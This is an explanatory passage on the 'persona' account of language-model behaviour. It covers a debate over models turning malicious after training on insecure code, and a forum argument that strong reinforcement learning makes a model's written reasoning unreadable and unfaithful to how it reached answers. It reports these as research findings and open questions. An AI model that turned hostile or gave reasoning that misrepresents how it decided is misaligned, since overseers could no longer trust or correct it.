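A commenter on Anthropic's post objected that the theory could have explained the opposite results just as easily. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so a model that stayed friendly after training on such code would also have seemed to confirm the theory. One of the researchers replied that the code in the experiment didn't look like ordinary carelessness, and that the theory only requires training to make malice more likely than before. The commenter admitted that the model trained on 19th-century bird names was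 harder to explain either way, but still wanted surprising predictions made in advance.

### Longer reinforcement learning

The persona account may also become less accurate as developers use more reinforcement learning. The forum post *how does reinforcement learning affect models* imagines a base model that has learned to imitate rude Larry, polite Bob and clever, honest Alice. SFT makes the model write more like Bob and Alice. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever works, even if none of the three would do it. As evidence, the post notes that strong reinforcement learning can make a model's written reasoning harder to read and less faithful to how it reached its answer. If training were only selecting Alice, the reasoning should still look human. The post concludes that light reinforcement learning may work like choosing a persona, but that the idea "completely breaks" when training is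 strong.

The post reports no experiment and does not specify when the change would happen. Unreadable reasoning is also ambiguous evidence, because the persona account predicts readable reasoning only if models treat that reasoning as the Assistant's thoughts. Anthropic's researchers say it is unclear whether models do so or treat it as rough work for producing the Assistant's reply.

In the comments on Anthropic's post, a contributor to the AI 2027 forecast expected longer training to distort the Assistant rather than replace it with a hidden agent. The result would still develop from the Assistant but might no longer resemble any character in the base model's training text, in which case human characters would be a poor guide to its behaviour.

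How soon models might develop agency that doesn't come from a persona depends partly on how much post-training can teach from scratch, and the evidence on that is mixed. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, while Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small models seemed to acquire the ability to solve hard chess puzzles. Anthropic's researchers expect bigger training runs to leave more room for such agency. But their impression was that the persona account didn't get worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, even as post-training grew substantially.

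A model could become less like any human character without losing much variety, since even long reinforcement learning on code reduced the variety of Olmo 3's programs far less than SFT did, if at all. Researchers could track the two changes separately by repeating the coin-flip experiment and a test of variety at several points in a long training run.
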